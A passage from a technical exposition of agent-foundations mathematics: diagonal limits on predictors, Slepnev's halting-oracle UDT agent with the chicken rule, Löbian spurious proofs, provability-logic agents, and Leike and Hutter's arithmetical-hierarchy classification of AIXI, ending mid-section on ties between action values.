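So no ordinary program's guesses about whether an agent settles can converge to the right answer for every agent. If they did, we could build a predictor that copies the simulator while the current guess is "yes" and forecasts 0 while it is "no". This predictor would settle on every agent and be right about every agent that settles, which we have just shown to be impossible.

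Whether an agent settles is a Σ⁰₂ question, because an agent settles if there is a step s such that, for all later steps t, its action at t is the same as at s. The question is also Σ⁰₂-*complete*, meaning that a program can translate every Σ⁰₂ question into a question about whether some agent settles. Given any question of the form "is there a y such that R(x, y, z) holds for all z?", where R is checkable, we build an agent that goes through y = 0, 1, 2, … and for each one searches for a z that makes R fail. Whenever it finds one, it changes its action and moves on to the next y. If some y has no such z, the agent searches forever at the first such y and never changes its action again. Otherwise, it keeps changing its action forever. *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011), from a Dartmouth logic course, use the same idea to prove that the question of whether a program halts on only finitely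 many inputs is Σ⁰₂-complete.

An agent can still verify in the limit that it settles by guessing "no" whenever its action changes and "yes" otherwise. With a halting oracle, it can reach the correct answer whether or not it settles, changing its guess at most once. It starts with "never settles" and switches to "settles" if the oracle shows, for some s, that its action never changes after step s.

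### Why a stronger oracle only moves the problem up

A deterministic oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If a predictor has a halting oracle and the agents are ordinary programs that stop once they choose, the predictor can forecast every agent's choice and tell which agents never choose. But an agent with the same oracle can run the predictor on its own number and do the opposite of what it predicts. This is why giving both players of Matching Pennies a halting oracle does not help them, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out. The three results on agents that settle still hold when predictors and agents share any deterministic oracle, because the proofs require only that programs have numbers, can use their own numbers, and can run one another step by step.

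The same thing happens to sequence predictors. A limit-computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but none can learn every limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg notes that repeating Putnam's argument with a halting oracle proves this, and that the pattern continues at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes how this affects Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. If the programs may use a deterministic oracle A, the mixture's probabilities for the next bit are limit-computable with A but not computable with A. A halting oracle for programs that use A makes these probabilities computable. However, if the hypotheses may also use this stronger oracle, the best predictor for the larger class is not computable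 with it.

A program can approach a limit-computable predictor, but Sterkenburg argues that anyone who uses one must decide when to stop and issue the current approximation as the forecast. Newcomb's predictor faces this decision because it has to fill the box at a definite time. If a program makes the decision, the forecasts are computable and the original diagonal argument defeats them. If no program can make it, the limit-computable predictor is not a method anyone could use.

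### Functions that contain their own program

Self-reference can also make prediction easy, as it did for the self-describing bit sequences above. A function f on the whole numbers is similarly self-describing if its first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes f. To learn f, a learner only has to guess program number f(0).

The class of self-describing functions is large. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) shows that for every computable function g, some self-describing function starts with its own program number and continues with g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on. No computable learner identifies every computable function, but a learner that just outputs the first value it sees identifies a copy of each one with that extra value in front.

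The learner has to accept that value without checking it. Zeugmann and Zilles prove that no computable learner can identify all self-describing functions if it must also, on any data, guess a program that reproduces the data so far. The recursion theorem gives a program that outputs its own number and then, at each step, outputs 0 if that makes the learner change its guess and 1 otherwise. No program reproduces both the continuation with 0 and the one with 1, so at least one of them forces a change, and the learner changes its guess at every step.

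Trusting such a clue becomes a problem when some functions lack it. A learner can identify every function that is 0 on all but finitely many inputs by guessing that the values seen so far continue with 0s forever. Jānis Bārzdiņš in 1974 and Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975 proved the non-union theorem, that two classes can each be learnable even though no computable learner identifies every function in both. The self-describing functions and the functions that are almost always 0 are two such classes.

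Zeugmann and Zilles give a proof that also covers learners whose guesses may keep changing, as long as all but finitely many are correct programs. Suppose a learner M succeeds on both classes. We write a program p that computes a function f with f(0) = p. To extend the values found so far, p considers adding no 0s, one 0, two 0s and so on. For each extension, it finds M's guess and runs the guessed program on the next input, doing all these runs in parallel. When one of them halts with some value v, p adds the corresponding number of 0s and then v + 1. The values so far followed by 0s forever are a function in the second class, so M must eventually guess programs that compute it, and the search therefore always succeeds. So f is computable and self-describing, but infinitely many of M's guesses about it are wrong.

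The values 5, 0, 0, 0 illustrate why combining the two methods fails. A learner that sees them could keep guessing program 5 until its output contradicts the data, but program 5 may run forever on some input and never produce a contradiction. A halting oracle removes this difficulty, as it did for learning all computable functions.

Case takes the theorem to suggest that science needs researchers with different cognitive styles. Without an oracle, one can alternate between the two learners' guesses, so that in the long run at least half are correct. One can also toss a coin at the start to choose which learner to follow, which succeeds on each function with probability at least ½.

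### Ways around the diagonal argument

Randomness also helps when an agent contradicts its own forecast. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a program that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer is wrong, because "yes" makes the program output 0 and "no" makes it output 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer. Reflective oracles extend this solution to all programs that consult them, but they give only the probability of a choice, not the choice itself.

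An agent that faces many similar choices can instead accept forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning that actions given a probability of about p occur in about a fraction p of cases. Suppose the agent takes action 1 whenever its forecast probability is below ½, and action 0 otherwise. If the forecasts for action 1 alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, the agent takes action 1 half the time, which matches the average forecast, but it always takes the action forecast as less likely. Checking the forecasts below ½ separately reveals the error, because the agent takes action 1 in all of those cases. According to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the statistician Philip Dawid noted that every forecasting system is uncalibrated on some sequence.

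A gentler test gives nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts, so errors on either side of ½ can cancel. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle passes every computable test of this kind on every sequence, if the total weight grows without bound. Logical inductors, which are computable, treat statements about their own probabilities similarly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". The claim is true if the agent's probability at that time is clearly below 80% and false if it is clearly above. On a series of such claims, a logical inductor's probabilities converge to 80%.

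An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can also prevent itself from proving in advance what it will do. Under the chicken rule, it immediately takes any action that its formal system proves it will not take. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a system that proves only true statements contains no such proof. The agent can then consider each action without having already proved that it will not take that action.

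## Choosing by proof search with a halting oracle

The chicken rule comes from work on *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent considers how good the world would be if its algorithm produced each possible output, and chooses the best one. This accounts for effects through predictions and copies of the agent, since they depend on the same algorithm. But it is unclear what "if the algorithm returned 1" means when the algorithm is a fixed program that returns 2. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, gave one precise answer in December 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, using an idea developed with Vladimir Nesov.

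### The universe and the agent

The universe is a program U that takes no input and returns a utility. The agent is a program A that U runs as a subroutine, and A has the full text of both programs. For Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the opaque box and action 2 taking both. U is then:

```
opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
return opaque if A() = 1, otherwise opaque + 1,000
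```

The first line is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both run the same A, so the prediction is always right.

A reasons with a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. S can express statements about programs because programs have numbers. An ordinary program can check whether a text is a valid proof, so it can search for a proof of any statement by going through all texts in order. Whether that search ever ends is a halting question, so the oracle can answer it. A uses the oracle only for such questions, in three steps:

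1. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a at once. (This is the chicken rule.)
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

### Why it takes one box

The proof that A takes only the opaque box has six lines.

1. S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000", because U sets the opaque box to 1,000,000 and returns that amount. S needs to know nothing about A except that both calls return the same value.
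2. S proves "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" in the same way.
3. Suppose S also proved a different utility for one of the actions, such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". Together with line 1, this would let S prove "A() ≠ 1".
4. The chicken rule would then make A return an action that S has ruled out, so S would have proved a false statement.
5. S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. So S proves no statement of the form "A() ≠ a", and no utilities except those in lines 1 and 2.
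6. The first step of A therefore has no effect, the second finds 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the third returns 1.

Only line 5 uses soundness. Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent, meaning it would prove some statement and its negation, but changed this after a reader objected. A consistent system can be unsound, for example PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent".

The discussion below Slepnev's post shows when consistency is enough. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for the action a that A tests first, then S also proves that this proof exists and therefore that A returns a, so S is inconsistent. For the action that A tests second, S would also have to prove that it has no proof ruling out the first. That would prove S consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. With two actions,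 it is enough that S stays consistent when we add the axiom "S is consistent".

S cannot prove that A takes one box. If it could, it would also prove "A() ≠ 2", and A would return 2. The six-line proof therefore uses a stronger system, such as the set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound.

### Proofs that the agent makes true

In logic, "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" is true whenever A() is not 1, whatever U does. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, describes how this can mislead an agent that has no oracle and acts on the first utility it proves for each action. Suppose it first finds proofs of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". It takes both boxes, and so both statements are true. The estimate of 0 for one box is a spurious counterfactual, and the agent never takes the action that would expose it. (Agents that learn from their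 own repeated choices can fail in a similar way.)

Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that shows such proofs can arise systematically. If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that S can show to be equivalent to "if S proves L, then φ". We can construct L with the same technique that gives a program its own number. If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and hence it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out within S, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves φ". Combining this with the theorem's assumption, S proves "if S proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So S proves L, and therefore φ.

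Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies Löb's theorem to a universe that pays 5 for one action and 10 for the other. Suppose S proves that the agent takes the 5. Then S proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, and hence that taking the 10 would yield 0. If the agent finds this proof before the proof that taking the 10 would yield 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. If this argument can be carried out in S, then S proves "if S proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5". By Löb's theorem, S proves that the agent takes the 5, and since S is sound, the agent does take it. The argument works only if S can prove enough about the order in which the agent searches. Otherwise the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10.

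Slepnev built a complete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), crediting Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program and acts on it if it is valid. The program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If a proof exists, the agent takes action 1, which makes the second half of the claim true because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem a proof does exist, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, even though action 2 would yield 10.

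This can also happen by accident. If the universe does a long calculation before paying the 10, the genuine proof has to work through that calculation, which the spurious proof can skip. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation leads to a payment of 0 instead, the same spurious proof makes the agent choose correctly, but for a bad reason.

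### Why not limit the length of proofs?

An earlier version of the agent had no oracle and searched all proofs up to a fixed length. Slepnev objected that this limit is a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the universe program alone. The agent misses the genuine proofs if the limit is too low, but without a limit, an agent that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a spurious one.

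Nesov describes a chicken rule for agents without an oracle. Suppose the genuine proofs have length at most L. Before looking for utilities, the agent checks all proofs of length up to slightly more than 2L, and if one of them rules out an action, it takes that action. A spurious proof of length at most L would combine with the genuine one into a proof that rules out the action and is short enough for the check to find. A sound system contains no such proof, so the agent finds the genuine proofs first.

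This requires knowing L. No program can compute a sufficient L for every universe, for the same reason that the halting guesser has no computable modulus of convergence. A reader of Nesov's post pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's text, so raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the genuine proofs do not depend on how the agent works.

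*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit, so such a limit does not by itself rule out Löb-style arguments.

### Why the oracle is not enough without the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether S proves that the action yields each one, and records the first that gets a yes. Suppose the list for the action worth 10 begins with 0, and the list for the action worth 5 begins with 1. If S proved that the agent doesn't take the action worth 10, the agent would record 0 for that action and either 1 or 5 for the other, so it would take the other. By Löb's theorem, S then proves that the agent doesn't take the action worth 10, and the agent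 gets 5.

These agents are guaranteed the best result only if every list begins with a utility at least as high as any possible one. This requirement has the same effect as the chicken rule. If S ruled out an action, the agent would assign that action the top utility and take an action assigned that utility, which would contradict the soundness of S.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. If such an agent immediately takes any action that has probability 0, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

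One reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the agent ignore any action that S rules out. But if S then proved that the agent takes a certain action, the agent would take that action whatever its utility.

### How uncomputable is the agent?

Slepnev and Nesov did not place their agent in the arithmetical hierarchy. The classification here and the early forecast example that follows are original and derived from their definitions and the limit lemma.

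With n actions, A asks the oracle at most 2n questions. For each action, it asks whether S rules the action out and whether S proves any utility for it. Each question is about whether a search for a proof halts. The search is an ordinary program, even though the statement it tries to prove is about A, which uses an oracle. When S proves a utility, an ordinary search finds it. If we count giving up as an output, A always halts when run with a halting oracle, so its output is limit-computable.

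No ordinary program can compute this output for every universe. Suppose the universe U first runs some program e and then returns a utility of 5 whatever A does. If e halts, S proves that each action yields a utility of 5, and A acts. If e never halts, U never returns anything. A then gives up, because it acts only if S proves that the chosen action makes U return a utility, and that statement is false. A program that computed A's output for every universe would therefore solve the halting problem.

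But if every action has a provable utility, an ordinary program can compute A's action and give a final answer. Since S is sound, S never proves that A won't take a particular action, so the program can skip the chicken rule, search until it finds a utility for each action, and output the best one. A must keep the rule, because having it in A's code prevents spurious proofs. S can prove what the ordinary program outputs, but it can't prove that A does the same, since that would require S to prove its own soundness.

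An agent that must always have a current action can use a revising version, R. At stage s, R looks at all proofs of length at most s. If one of them proves that A won't take some action, R chooses that action. Otherwise R chooses the action with the highest utility proved so far, or a default action if no utility has been proved. In Newcomb's problem, if the proof about taking both boxes is the shorter one, R first chooses both boxes and then switches to one. Each new utility causes at most one change, so with n actions R changes its choice at most n times. If every action has a provable utility, R settles on A's action. If only some do, R settles on the best of those, and if none do, it keeps its default. A gives up in both of these cases.

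### A predictor that reads an early guess

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses A's final action. Suppose instead that it must fill the box at some stage k, and that it puts in the million exactly when R's guess at stage k is 1. R and A now reason about this new universe. R's guess at stage k is the result of a finite computation, so S can prove what it is by tracing the computation. S then proves one of the following pairs of utilities:

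| R's guess at stage k | Utility of one box | Utility of both boxes | Final action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | Both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 | Both boxes | 1,000 |

In either case, the agent finally takes both boxes, because its final action no longer affects the forecast. Choosing a later stage k doesn't help, since the contents of the box still depend only on a guess R has already made.

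The payoff now depends on R's default action. A proof that traces R's first k stages is much longer than k, so R cannot have found it by stage k. Unless there is a shorter proof, R has found no utility for either action by then, and it guesses its default. R gets 1,001,000 if its default is one box and 1,000 if its default is both boxes.

### The version in provability logic

In 2015 Fallenstein translated this kind of agent into *provability logic*, following a proposal by Slepnev. Its formulas combine letters that stand for statements with "and", "or", "not", "if" and the symbol □, which means "PA proves that". *From halting oracles to modal logic* begins with a universe that returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. Replacing 10 and 5 with 1,000,000 and 1,000 gives Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

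The agent looks for a way to get 10. If PA proves that action 1 yields 10, it takes action 1. Otherwise it takes action 2, whether or not PA proves that action 2 yields 10. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the universe returns 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

a ↔ □(a → u)  and  u ↔ a.

Replacing u with a gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves that a implies a, so a is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

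In general, the formula for the agent refers to itself, but every letter in it is inside a □. This matches the setup, in which the agent can prove things about the universe but cannot run it, while the universe can run the agent. Johan van Benthem states the theorem of de Jongh, Sambin and Bernardi that any such formula has a solution that doesn't refer to itself. A program can find this solution, and all solutions are logically equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* says that a program can also decide whether the logic proves a given formula, though this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

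A program can work out the agent's action by a series of guesses. At stage 0, it counts every statement that begins with □ as true. At each later stage, it counts □φ as true only if φ came out true at every earlier stage. Suppose the agent in the example asks about action 2 first. It then takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10 and doesn't prove that action 2 does:

a ↔ □(a → u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u).

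At stage 0 both □ statements count as true, so a and u are both false. This makes ¬a → u false, so from stage 1 onwards the second □ statement is false and a is true. The agent takes action 1, although PA cannot prove that it does.

A □ statement that becomes false stays false, so each one changes at most once. If a stage gives every □ statement the same value as the previous stage, no value changes again. The guesses therefore have a computable modulus of convergence, and the program can detect when it has finished.

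This version has no explicit chicken rule. The agent asks about the best outcome first. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action yields the best outcome, and the agent would take an action with such a proof. When this agent asks about action 1 first, PA proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore also has a spurious proof that action 2 yields 10, but the agent has already acted and never uses it.

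The method requires finitely many actions and outcomes, and a universe that a formula of this kind can describe. Such a universe can depend on what the agent does and on what PA proves about it, but it cannot run an arbitrary program. The method therefore does not apply to the universe used in the proof that A is uncomputable, because that universe first runs program e.

### Where the agent gives up or chooses badly

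The agent gives up if S proves no utility for one of its actions, and Slepnev notes that a universe where this happens is easy to write. A reader proposed counting the missing utilities as 0. Slepnev agreed that this rule would work but would not call its choices optimal. The construction is meant for "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action affects the utility. In an unfair problem, the universe can defeat any agent by punishing it for having a particular program.

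Step 3 also assumes that the agent can compare utilities. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general. A halting oracle can compare two computable real numbers, but it cannot always compare two that are only limit-computable.

Even if PA proves only one utility for each action, that utility may be wrong. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that this yields 10. But PA can prove that action 1 yields 0, as follows. If the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and therefore that action 1 implies PA's consistency. PA also proves that the agent takes action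 1, by checking the first proof. PA then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0. The agent therefore takes action 2, although PA is in fact consistent and action 1 would seem to yield 10. The chicken rule does not prevent this, because PA never proves that the agent won't take action 1. By Löb's theorem, Slepnev's three-step agent also takes the 5 if it uses PA and tests action 1 first.

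Games between different agents are harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players run A and have the same payoffs, S proves that they act alike, so A compares only the two matching outcomes and cooperates. Slepnev had no good solution for players with different programs, and no starting point for different payoffs. He tried to prove in the discussion that A gives up when it meets a player that cooperates only if S proves that the two act alike, but a reader found a fatal gap in the argument.

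A predictor that is weaker than the agent can also cause trouble. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases. In the first, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length. ZFC proves that PA is sound and that PA can trace the agent's limited search. ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent concludes that taking one box yields 1,000,000, so it takes one box and receives the million.

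The second case swaps the two searches. PA can now prove how the predictor's limited search turns out, and therefore what the predictor puts in the opaque box. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, and if it is empty, that taking both yields 1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1,000. A commenter argued that taking both boxes may be correct here, because the agent's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent.

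Nesov suggests that the agent could apply a chicken rule to the predictor, taking both boxes if it can prove within a fixed number of steps that the predictor forecasts one box. The agent then could not predict, within those steps, a sound predictor that forecasts one box only when it has a proof. The agent might also remain simple enough for the predictor to forecast. Nesov leaves open the problem of proving that both would then settle on one box.

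## Where ideal reinforcement learners stand in the hierarchy

Slepnev's agent has the full text of its universe, but an agent that has to learn about its world by acting in it needs a different ideal. The best-known one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a *reinforcement learner*, meaning that it receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses actions by exhaustive planning. Leike and Hutter placed AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy in one paper and its method of prediction in another, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). They merged and corrected the two papers in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017).

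### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal machine U that reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and never erases anything. Feed it coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where p runs over the inputs that make U print x, with no bits to spare, and |p| is the length of p in bits. An input of 10 bits adds about 0.001 to the sum and one of 20 bits about 0.000001, so strings with short programs are the most probable. The probability that x continues with the bit b is M(xb)/M(x).

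Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable distribution μ generates the bits. The expected sum of all squared errors is at most about 0.35 K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this expected total is at most 347 over the whole infinite sequence.

M is lower semicomputable for the same reason as Ω, since a program can add 2^(−|p|) whenever an input p finishes printing x. But no program can approximate M to a stated precision. If one could, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence whose first t bits had probability at most 0.6ᵗ under M. This is impossible because the sequence would have a program, which would keep that probability above a fixed positive number, while 0.6ᵗ falls toward zero as t grows.

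The prediction M(xb)/M(x) is a ratio of two numbers that are each approximated from below, so its approximations can go up and down. It is limit-computable because M(x) is never 0. It is not lower semicomputable, by the argument about predictors approached from below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, uses that argument in place of an earlier, longer proof.

### Programs that stop printing

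Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A function that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*, and one that never does is a *measure*. Suppose that after x the next bit is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and that the output stops with probability 0.2. Solomonoff's normalisation scales the two predictions up to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio. The *measure mixture* instead discards every program whose total output is finite. Leike and Hutter classify all the variants:

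| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| M, normalised | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |
| Measure mixture, normalised | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |

The measure mixture is harder because whether a program prints forever is a Π⁰₂ question. To prove this, Leike and Hutter design a special universal machine. The program pₙ prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another 0 each time program n halts. Its output is infinite exactly when program n halts on every input. The machine runs pₙ on a single input of n + 2 bits, and all its other inputs together give every string the same weight as its bitwise opposite. The string of n + 1 ones and a zero outweighs its opposite, by 2^(−n−2),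 exactly when program n halts on every input. If a program could approach both weights in the limit, it could also decide in the limit whether program n halts on every input, which is impossible. Nobody has shown whether the result holds for every universal machine.

### AIXI and its relatives

At each time step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Actions and percepts come from finite lists. An environment ν gives the probability of each series of percepts, depending on the actions. A discount γₜ determines how much a reward at step t counts, and Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … is the finite total from step t onwards. The value of a policy after a history h of t − 1 steps is

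V(h) = (1/Γₜ) Σₖ γₖ Σ rₖ ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, aₜ…aₖ).

The outer sum runs over steps k from t onwards, and the inner sum over all possible percepts from step t to step k. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The value of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

Leike and Hutter compare three agents that maximise value. AIMU knows its environment, which is computable and never stops producing percepts. AINU also knows its environment, but a program may only be able to approach the probabilities from below, and the environment may end. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it plans against the mixture

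ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

of all environments of AINU's kind, with weights w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). The mixture covers every world that an ordinary program can simulate, though not one that contains a second AIXI. Since ξ is itself an environment of AINU's kind, every upper bound for AINU also holds for AIXI.

No program computes AIXI's choices, whichever universal machine defines the weights. If one did, an environment could run it, give reward 0 while the agent makes the same choices as AIXI, and give reward 1 at every step from the first departure onwards. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. While AIXI acted in it, the value of AIXI's own policy would fall towards 0 as AIXI learned to predict the rewards. The value of departing would never fall below w, because every percept would be consistent with this environment and so its posterior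 weight would stay at least w. AIXI would therefore eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

### Rewards in worlds that end

The formula for V counts each reward with the probability of reaching it. Hutter's book of 2005 defines value differently, by adding up the rewards along each history as far as step m and then letting m grow:

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) limₘ Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

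Leike and Hutter call V the *recursive* value and W the *iterative* value. The two agree if the environment never ends. If it can end, W leaves out all the rewards in histories that end, including rewards the agent has already received. Maximising W therefore amounts to assuming that the agent will survive forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to an endless future without rewards. An agent that maximises V takes the first action, but one that maximises W takes the second, because the first has an iterative value of 0.

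This assumption also makes W harder to compute. In V, looking further ahead only adds nonnegative terms, so a program can approach the sum from below, and dividing by the probability of the history makes the result limit-computable. In W, looking further ahead can lower the sum, because fewer histories reach step m as m increases. A program has to find a limit for each m and then a limit of those limits, which moves W up a level in the hierarchy. The measure mixture has the same problem.

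The end of an environment is usually interpreted as the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, see no strong reason to think that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the result is again the recursive value.

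Otherwise, the readings can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the discounts are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk that the environment ends. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that the environment ends before giving the reward. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the pessimistic agent still assumes a reward of at least 1 per step after the percepts stop.

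| Policy | Iterative value | Recursive value (death) | Worst-case value (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value is lower semicomputable for a wide class of utility functions, while the value under the death reading may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative. They point out that this does not directly improve the result for AIXI, because Leike and Hutter's proof needs only limit computability.

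### The classification

The table gives Leike and Hutter's levels for each agent. "At most" and "at least" mark upper and lower bounds on the difficulty of the policy. A lower bound of Π⁰₂-*hard*, for example, means that a program can translate every Π⁰₂ question into a question about what the agent does after some history.

| Agent | Rewards | Optimal: at most | Optimal: at least | ε-optimal: at most | ε-optimal: at least |
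|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Any of the kinds below | Δ⁰₂ | – | Δ⁰₁ | – |
| AINU | Finite lifetime, or discounted with recursive value | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI | Finite lifetime, or discounted with recursive value | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AINU | Discounted with iterative value | Δ⁰₄ | Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard |
| AIXI | Discounted with iterative value | Δ⁰₄ | Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard |

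The lower bounds for AINU hold in specially built environments, and those for AIXI hold for specially built universal machines. For agents with a finite lifetime m, the classification treats m as part of the input, because if m were fixed, there would be only finitely many policies and some program would contain the best one.

A Π⁰₂-hard policy cannot be limit-computable, but a Σ⁰₁-hard one can be, as the halting problem is. So for some universal machines, no program can approach iterative AIXI in the limit, even with a tolerance of ε. For exact recursive AIXI, the proved lower bound does not settle whether the policy is limit-computable. The abstract of the 2017 paper states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the paper's proofs establish this only for the iterative version.

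Leike and Hutter prove that ε-optimal AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hard by, in effect, rewarding the agent for correct answers to halting questions. After a signal that encodes a number n, one action gives a reward of ½ at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. They build a universal mixture in which this environment has weight ½ and the original mixture ξ has weight ⅛. The second action is better by at least ½ − ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛ if program n halts, and the first is better by at least ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛ if it doesn't. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore answer correctly.

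Agents that seek information instead of reward have the same upper bounds as recursive AIXI if they look only a finite number of steps ahead. With an infinite discounted horizon, the bounds are one level higher, because information measures such as entropy can fall as the horizon grows.

### Ties that no program can recognise

The recursive value is limit-computable, but the best upper bound for exactly optimal policies is one level higher because they require comparing actions. The guesses at two actions' values eventually stay in the right order if the values differ, but if the values are equal, the order may keep changing forever. For example, the guess for one action might always be ½ while the k-th guess for the other is ½ + (−½)ᵏ.

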